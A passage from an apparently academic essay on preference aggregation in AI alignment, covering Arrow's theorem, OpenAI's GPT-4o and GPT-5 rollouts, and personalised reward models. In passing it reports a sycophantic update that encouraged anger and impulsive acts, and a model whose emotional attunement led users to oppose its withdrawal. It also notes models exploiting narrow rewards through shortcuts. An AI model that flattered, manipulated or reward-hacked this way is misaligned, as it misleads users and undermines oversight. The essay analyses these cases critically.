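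For a short time, then, OpenAI was running the new weights with a new system prompt. The answers changed for everyone who received that prompt, although the weights stayed the same. A software failure had a similar effect in August. GPT-5 in ChatGPT automatically chooses between several models, and on launch day the part that makes this choice failed for several hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the failure made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". It didn't change any model's weights either. Users can therefore share an outcome because of common instructions or software, as well as common weights.

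After the April update, an individual user could ask for blunter answers in her custom instructions, a standing text about how she wants ChatGPT to respond, but she couldn't restore the earlier version for herself. When OpenAI restored it, everyone who had liked the new manner lost it. On this evidence, the release and the rollback were both shared outcomes, which supports the rejoinder.

They are weaker evidence for an Arrow-style problem, which also requires people to disagree. The early testers' approval suggests that some users liked the flattering version, but neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number who wanted to keep it. If nearly everyone who saw the consequences wanted the old version back, unanimity would have settled the matter. The events of August show disagreement much more clearly.

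### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its notes for that day, quoted in Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), listed GPT-4o among several models it was retiring. When an account received GPT-5, it immediately lost access to the older models, and old conversations continued with the new one. The dates below come from Willison's post and OpenAI's notices.

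| Date | OpenAI's decision | Who could then use GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Starts replacing older models with GPT-5 | Nobody whose account had received GPT-5 |
| 8 August 2025 | Promises to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the Plus plan | Plus subscribers, once restored |
| 12 August 2025 | Puts GPT-4o in the standard menu of models | All paying users |
| 15 August 2025 | Makes GPT-5's default manner warmer | All paying users |
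| 13 February 2026 | Retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Business, enterprise and education customers, in assistants they had configured |
| 3 April 2026 | Ends that exception | Nobody |

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal, and OpenAI announced GPT-4o's February retirement 15 days ahead. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 comparison of GPT models, says that software developers also lost access to GPT-4o that month. But OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the model remains available through the API, which developers use to build it into their own products. ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 in October 2026.

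Many of the protesters had lost something in their own conversations. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion. Other users had spent time learning its quirks and building their work around its answers. Another common complaint was that users could no longer choose the model. The posts all come from people who had joined the protest, so they don't show how many users overall felt the same way.

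Other people were content with GPT-5 or disliked GPT-4o's manner. IBNS's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* (2025) reports that Altman acknowledged users held "very different opinions" of the two models. In a post quoted by The Independent, he promised a version of GPT-5 that would be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". A single default could not suit both groups, as Altman conceded by adding "to most users".

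Some opinions concerned other people's conversations. Futurism criticised OpenAI for giving in to users who wanted the flattery back, arguing that flattery had contributed to delusions and breaks from reality. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) finds that some campaigners for GPT-4o appealed to the public interest and equal access as well as their own loss.

Any method that starts from users' preferences faces a further complication, because the model itself may shape those preferences. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Arrow's framework takes people's rankings as given, so if a released model changes how people rank the next release, the result may depend on which version they used first.

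### A possible cycle among release plans

August's disagreement could have taken the form that causes trouble for majority voting. Suppose that OpenAI had considered three plans:

- Plan A offers only GPT-5, with its original reserved manner.
- Plan B offers the same GPT-5 and keeps GPT-4o on the menu.
- Plan C offers only GPT-5, with a warmer manner.

Suppose also that users fall into three groups of equal size. Each group's opinion resembles one that someone voiced at the time or a reason OpenAI later gave, but the rankings and group sizes are invented.

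| Group | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attached to GPT-4o | B, C, A | If they can't keep the old model, they want a warmer new one |
| Like the reserved manner | A, B, C | Plan B lets them keep it, but they want OpenAI to concentrate on one model |
| Like warmth but think GPT-4o harms other people | C, A, B | They want a warmer GPT-5 and don't want anyone to use GPT-4o |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two groups to one. This is the same cycle as in the question about the colleague's expenses, except that the alternatives are now whole releases.

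The cycle depends on two assumptions. The second group ranks A above B only because keeping GPT-4o takes effort away from the model they use, and the third group puts B last only because of what GPT-4o might do to others. If offering extra models took no effort away from the others and people cared only about their own answers, OpenAI could offer GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-5, and everyone would have their favourite, like Ann and Ben in the shop with 24 of each fruit.

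OpenAI responded to complaints rather than to a vote. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers were cancelling their subscriptions at the time. Altman also said that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed. Counting the people who pick a model each day is much like holding an election that counts only first choices. It leaves out how people rank the other models and how much they would mind losing their favourite.

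### Choosing from a menu

A defender of the reply can point out that OpenAI responded in August by no longer making one choice for everybody. After 12 August, paying users could select GPT-4o while others used GPT-5. Users could also adjust the newer models' manner. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list four optional personalities at GPT-5's launch: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI added more styles in November and controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headings and emojis in December.

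These settings work even though many users share the same weights. A personality is at least partly a set of written instructions that ChatGPT adds to the conversation, so two users who type "explain recursion" but have chosen different personalities are in effect sending different prompts. Premise 5 of the reply requires this of users who want different answers. Training a model on each user's preferences is a more ambitious way to give users the different answers they want.

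But although each user can choose among the options, the provider decides what those options are. In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the style by then called Nerdy and moved the people who had chosen it to the default. Business and education customers can switch on some older models, but OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* limits this to a transition period. For people who had adapted their work to GPT-4o's particular behavior, warmth controls are also a poor substitute.

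A setting can also affect people who never choose it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant only for the Nerdy style. That style accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. During training, however, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI suspects that later training spread the habit by reusing the model's own answers as examples. This is an example, in a commercial product, of the spillover between prompts described earlier, though it is much milder than the praise for Nazis.

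The settings were still clearly useful. The 78-fold difference means the same model behaved very differently for people who had chosen the style than for people who hadn't. Menus and settings therefore gave part of the release decision back to individual users, while OpenAI kept control of the options, the default and each option's end date.

### Cost and policy

In the linear model with one feature, no parameter setting could make the patient's answers cautious and the client's frank. OpenAI did not have this constraint with GPT-4o and GPT-5, because they were separate models and it could run both, as it did for paying users for six months. In April it also still had the earlier version, and before the release it had given the new version to some users and the old one to the rest. Since October 2026, the chat models have differed by plan. Most paying users get GPT-6 Sol, and those on the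 free and cheapest plans get GPT-6 Luna.

Part of what users had in common in these episodes therefore came from cost. When OpenAI restored the older models in August 2025, it offered GPT-4.5 only on the expensive Pro plan because the model needed so many chips. OpenAI (2026) justified the final retirement of GPT-4o by saying it wanted to focus on the models most people use, and reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. For every 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people. The figure probably understates demand, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and, if the 0.1 per cent is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of them may have been unable to select it.

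Chips and engineers' time are scarce, so users who prefer different models compete for them even when they care only about their own answers. A larger budget would ease this conflict without changing how the models learn.

OpenAI could have kept the flattering version from the April update as an option for users who liked it, at some expense. But it had described that version as validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, and it treated this as a safety concern. It therefore had to decide whether users should be free to choose such a model, and money would not have settled that. The same question would arise if every user had a separate copy of the weights.

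## Personalised rewards and separate models

OpenAI's menus let each user choose among a few versions of ChatGPT. For the reply to be true, each user's answers would have to follow her own preferences, whatever anyone else prefers. Developers can work towards this with several designs, which differ in what users still share.

| Design | What belongs to each user | What users still share |
|---|---|---|
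| Information in the prompt | A text about her, such as instructions or past messages | All the weights |
| Personal reward | A parameter vector θ_i that says how much each feature matters to her | The features φ, and often the model that writes the answers |
| Personal adapter | A small set of extra weights | The large model that the adapter modifies |
| Separate model | All the weights | Nothing inside the model |

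Putting information in the prompt takes the fewest resources of any design, and ChatGPT's personalities work at least partly this way. Cristina Gârbacea points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that it needs no further training. But a long history has to fit into a limited space, and in her view prompts steer a model's surface behaviour better than its reasoning. Results also differ between models. In the earlier experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, stating the user's party changed Mistral's answers much more often than Qwen's.

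Adapters go further, because training one can change how the model responds to one person without changing the shared weights. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. Prompts are still coupled within each adapter or separate model. Training a lawyer's adapter on her corrections to contracts might also change the answers she gets about her health. But only she is affected, so she can weigh one effect against the other herself, and the coupling does not put her in conflict with other people.

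### A personal parameter on shared features

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each user i her own parameter vector but the same features as everyone else:

r_i(x, y) = θ_i · φ(x, y).

Their method learns the shared features along with the personal parameters. It condenses the long list of features that a pretrained model computes into a much shorter one.

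Sharing features greatly reduces the data needed. Suppose there are 1,000 users, 4,096 pretrained features and 8 shared features, each a weighted sum of the pretrained ones. Training then has to find 4,096 × 8 + 1,000 × 8 = 40,768 weights. Giving each user a separate weight on every pretrained feature would require about 4.1 million, and few people make enough comparisons to determine 4,096 weights.

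Once training has fixed φ, developers can set one user's θ_i without changing anyone else's. If they then train a policy on each user's reward, the users' outcomes form a product set, as the reply requires. But no user can get anything that the shared features don't express. Park and colleagues assume that, for each user, some θ_i reproduces the true reward exactly, in which case this limit would exclude nothing.

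That assumption fails in this invented case. Three people ask a model to explain recursion. An engineer wants a terse answer and a student wants a long one. The third is blind and uses a screen reader, so she wants an answer without a diagram and doesn't mind its length. Each values their preferred kind of answer 3 points above the other kind. Before training, half the model's answers are long, and a diagram appears in 80 per cent of the long ones and 20 per cent of the terse ones. The reward model has a single feature, which is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a terse one. Each person compares many pairs of these answers, and β = 1.

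| Share of answers that suit the user | Before training | One θ for everyone | Personal θ_i | Personal θ_i, with a feature for diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50% | 59% | 95% | 95% |
| Student | 50% | 41% | 95% | 95% |
| Blind user | 50% | 55% | 66% | 95% |

Personal parameters work almost perfectly for the engineer and the student. For the blind user, training gives θ₃ ≈ −1.2, which represents a preference for terse answers, because those usually lack diagrams. The model therefore gives her a terse answer 77 per cent of the time, but a third of all her answers still contain a diagram. Raising β could reduce that share only to about a fifth, because a fifth of terse answers have diagrams.

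More comparisons from her wouldn't help either. When she chooses between two long answers, one with a diagram and one without, both have the same features, so the model predicts a 50 per cent chance for each whatever θ₃ is. Adding a feature for diagrams would solve her problem, but it would change φ, which all three share.

### Other users determine the features

The coupling now comes through the shared features φ instead of θ, and those features depend on what the whole population cares about. Park and colleagues assume that users' parameter vectors spread fairly evenly over all the shared features, so that the pooled data contain enough information about each one. This assumption fails if only a handful of people have a particular concern.

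*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) shows that a simple learning method's total losses stay below a fixed limit, however long it runs, if users are diverse enough. Together, their parameter vectors must cover every direction in the features that could change some user's best answer. Otherwise, the total losses of every method in a broad class grow at least logarithmically.

A person who joins later has even less influence on the features. *LoRe* (2025) learns a set of shared reward functions from the first users, then keeps them fixed and learns only how to weight them for each newcomer. If the first users were all sighted and indifferent to diagrams, the blind user would have to rely on features learned from other people's preferences.

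Choosing the features can itself create an Arrow problem. Suppose a developer has room for only two of three features: length, diagrams and tone. People may rank the importance of these features in any order, so they may also rank the three possible omissions in any order. Arrow's theorem then applies to the choice of what to omit, even though each person cares only about her own answers. This is an inference, not a published result. The limit is also more practical than fundamental, since a developer with more data and computing power could include all three features.

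Users with personal rewards often still share a model. A developer may have one model write several answers and use each user's reward to pick among them, instead of training a separate policy for each user. If the shared model never writes the answer someone wants, no personal reward can select it.

### How well personal rewards predict people's choices

Kang calls the evidence mixed because some studies report gains from personalisation while others find that ordinary methods do as well or better. Recent work gives reasons to doubt several of the gains.

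In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) measured what the personal part of a reward model adds. They split each user's weights into a part shared by all users and a personal deviation, fitted both, and then set all the deviations to zero. Accuracy should fall if individual preferences matter to the predictions.

They applied this to 200 users from the Community Alignment data, with a median of 225 usable comparisons each. The full model predicted about 67 per cent of new choices, against 64 per cent for the publicly available reward model it started from. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within chance variation. For 60 people new to the model, learning a personal deviation from five comparisons made predictions about 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the common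 weights alone. More comparisons removed this harm but brought no gain. Personal weights also gave no reliable benefit on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with about 1,500 people from 75 countries.

The researchers planted individual preferences in a dataset to test whether their method could find such preferences at all. The table compares weights fitted to all users with weights fitted to the individual user.

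| Data | Everyone's weights | The user's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Invented users with conflicting tastes | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM, with a planted disagreement between two groups | 57% | 88% |
| Community Alignment, as collected | 67% | 67% |

These checks show that the method can detect some personal differences. They don't rule out the blind user's problem, because both planted preferences lay along directions that the shared features already contained. The real users might agree about most of what the features capture and disagree about something the features miss. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what the method can recover with its features and data, and don't claim that individual preferences are absent. Wojtowicz and colleagues' earlier figure of 74.5 per cent on Community Alignment doesn't contradict this conclusion, because it measures how well separate vectors predict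 people's choices, not how much better they do than a common one.

Eldagla and colleagues also found an error behind the high accuracy reported for *LoRe*. The released code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick out the preferred response by its punctuation. When both responses were in the same format, accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the general reward model.

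Other tests make individual differences easier to find than they may be in practice. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), for example, uses 84 simulated users, each played by a language model with two randomly chosen traits, such as a preference for long or short answers. These users differ by design, often in ways a reward model can easily measure. The method also needs several people to judge the same prompts, which the original PRISM data don't provide.

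*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test built from 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met the asker's requirements and another that deliberately ignored them. A reward model succeeds if it scores the first response higher. The table gives the success rates of four reward models of the same size. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes VPL as adjusting the reward with hidden variables that summarise a user's past choices, and PAL as representing each user as an ideal point in a shared space.

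| Reward model | Art | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, general-purpose | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry training | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

VPL beat ordinary training by 6 to 10 points on two of the subjects, but it didn't clearly beat the general-purpose model on any of them. PAL did about as well as guessing. The test puts both methods at a disadvantage because it has only one question per user, and they normally learn from a person's repeated choices. Gemini 3 Flash got the highest score on any subject, 75.9 per cent, without any information about the user. It had also written the responses, which may have helped it. Human raters found the responses that ignored a user's requirements somewhat less helpful in general, so a judge could get some pairs right without knowing who the user was.

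Descriptions of the user can also fail. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested SynthesizeMe, a method that gives a language model a persona for the user and asks it to judge responses. The method achieved only 1 to 2 per cent of the improvement possible with a perfect choice from 64 candidates. The same kind of judge did no worse without the persona.

Gârbacea is more optimistic. She writes that personalised models do 15 to 30 per cent better than others on a benchmark called LaMP, and credits the figure to Salemi and colleagues (2024). Even if the figure is right, it is little evidence about personal rewards. As *Rethinking Personalized Generation* explains, LaMP supplies each user's history but no record of which responses she prefers, so nobody can use it to fit a θ_i to her choices. A gain on LaMP shows that a model can use what someone has written before.

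Personalisation can also have drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. Where users strongly disagreed, the methods' performance differed by up to 36 per cent, so the choice of method matters most in the cases that motivate personalisation. They also report that personalisation can reduce models' safety alignment by up to 20 per cent.

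### Gârbacea's case for individual preferences

Weak results so far don't show that developers should stop trying. Gârbacea argues that a reward model fitted to everyone serves an "average user" who may not exist. In her example, 60 per cent of annotators want direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats. She adds that the harm accumulates for people in the minority on several matters. If opinions divided 60 to 40 on three unrelated matters, a model that followed the majority each time would suit only 22 per cent of people on all three, and would suit 6 per cent on none.

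She uses Arrow's theorem only to motivate this argument. She writes that its formal conditions "do not transfer directly", because the theorem concerns rankings of separate alternatives, whereas RLHF fits a continuous reward to probabilities. She takes from it the lesson that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. Her reason for doubting that the theorem applies differs from the reply's, and it may concede too much, because training at a single prompt can amount to the Borda rule, and Arrow's theorem covers rules of that kind.

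Gârbacea also claims that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, because people with unusual preferences gain and nobody else loses. That is true if personal models put no burden on others and people care only about their own answers. She doesn't assume that this always holds, and warns that a society may lose the common knowledge that public debate depends on if everyone gets answers that confirm what they already believe. No one can prevent that loss by changing their own settings. One model for everybody carries the opposite risk. She cites a finding that prolonged use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70 per cent.

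### The rules that stay the same for everyone

Her answer to such risks is "bounded personalization", which lets users change some things and fixes others for everybody. She divides a model's behaviour by its effects:

- Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise mainly affect the user, and developers can personalise them freely.
- Answers on sensitive or value-laden subjects need safeguards, such as openness about how the model adapts and a way for users to correct it.
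- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms other people must be the same for all, whatever a user wants.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests a technical version, in which a shared safety model filters what the personal rewards select. It gives the further reason that a model can exploit a reward fitted to a few of one person's judgements more easily than one fitted to many people's, so it may learn shortcuts that score well on the reward without pleasing the person.

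If everyone had self-regarding preferences and answers had no effect on others, hardly anyone would want the fixed rules to bind other people. Someone who wanted to avoid dangerous instructions could block them for herself. The rules are worth having because people care what a model tells others, or suffer from what others do with its answers. Anyone who defends bounded personalisation therefore accepts that the reply's assumption of self-regarding preferences is false on some subjects.

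For those subjects, the rules are themselves a collective choice. Suppose five people vote on whether to forbid each of three kinds of request, about locks, medicines and violent stories, or leave it to users' settings. If their opinions follow the pattern of the earlier votes on those prompts, voting on each rule separately again produces a set of rules that most of them like less than its opposite, and votes between complete sets form a cycle. Personalising everything else doesn't change either result, because these rules must be the same for everyone.

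People may also disagree about where the boundary lies. A claim about whether a political party is fascist could count as a matter of emphasis, a sensitive subject or misinformation that harms the public. Gârbacea recognises that the boundary must be legitimate and proposes transparent deliberation with a right to contest the outcome, as in lawmaking. This is a reasonable way to set the boundary, and it confirms that setting it is a collective choice.

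OpenAI already divides its rules in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. If a user asks ChatGPT to mock her, it should generally do so, because her request overrides a low-level rule that discourages abuse. But it should refuse to help her make a bomb, whatever instructions she gives. OpenAI describes the fixed rules as relatively few and mostly prohibitions.

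OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) aims to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible. It treats the lower-level rules as defaults that users or developers can override. When a company that builds a product on the model overrides a default, the change can affect everyone who uses that product. An individual user may therefore be unable to change some rules that are adjustable in principle.

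### Splitting people into groups

Developers could build separate models for several groups, rather than one for everyone or one for each person. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant. If the disagreement is serious, it may be better to split up than to take a minority somewhere they really dislike. Developers could form the groups in advance, for example by country, or collect everyone's feedback first and then group people by their answers. A group that felt badly served by an existing system might also pool its resources and build its own.

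Park and colleagues propose grouping people by their feedback, because training a language model for every individual "may be impractical". They train a fixed number of reward models that together explain people's choices as well as possible, and assign each person to the model that fits her best. With more groups, each model suits its members better but is trained on fewer comparisons.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what users can gain from separate models. Three equally common types of user want summaries. All three value a medium-length summary at 1. Type A values a long one at 4, type B values a short one at 4, and all other values are 0. The usual training favours medium summaries, which none of them likes very much. The table extends the example to several models, each of which always writes summaries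 of one length.

| Models | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One, short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Two, long for A and short for B and C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Three, one for each type | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Two models achieve most of the possible gain, but type C gets nothing from sharing a model with type B. B and C still face a smaller version of the original conflict within their group. Arrow's theorem still applies after the split to any group with at least two members and three options.

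Individual reward models are also useful to a developer who wants to make a collective choice by training a single policy. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to find the policy with the highest average reward, because they don't show how strongly each type feels. A developer therefore needs some information about who made which comparisons. They conclude that, of the reliable approaches, training individual reward models and combining them needs the least data, though the models are costly to train and store. They add that one policy may be preferable where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

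Conitzer and colleagues raise objections to having several systems. Splitting may divide people needlessly, as when friends who wanted to eat together end up in different restaurants. It may also be impossible where an institution has to act as one. If the United States government needs a system that affects all its citizens, adopting two would be like dividing the country.

Their remaining objection is that systems with different goals may come into conflict. Diners in one restaurant don't usually spoil the food in another, but two AI systems that book appointments for their users may compete for the same slot. Each user's result then depends on what the other's system does, even if the systems share no weights, features or training data. This coupling comes from the world the systems act in, so no change to the models' design would remove it.

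### Answers that affect people who never asked

Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment, as Reddy reports it, fits these cases. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues the goals of its owner or operator, and social alignment when it pursues what is good for society as a whole. A system can have direct alignment without social alignment. For example, it might help the owner of a social network increase the time people spend there while making political divisions worse.

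Reddy interprets Mishra's argument for narrow models as choosing direct alignment over social alignment. Korinek and Balwit reject that choice. They hold that Arrow's theorem still allows partial social alignment on matters where people broadly agree.

A personal reward model is a tool for direct alignment. Suppose a landlord asks his model for a letter that will frighten a tenant into moving out. His θ_i may give a threatening letter a very high reward, and if only his preferences count, the model should write it. The tenant sent no prompt and rated no response, so the landlord's reward doesn't reflect the tenant's interests. Giving the tenant his own model would help him reply, but he would still receive the letter.
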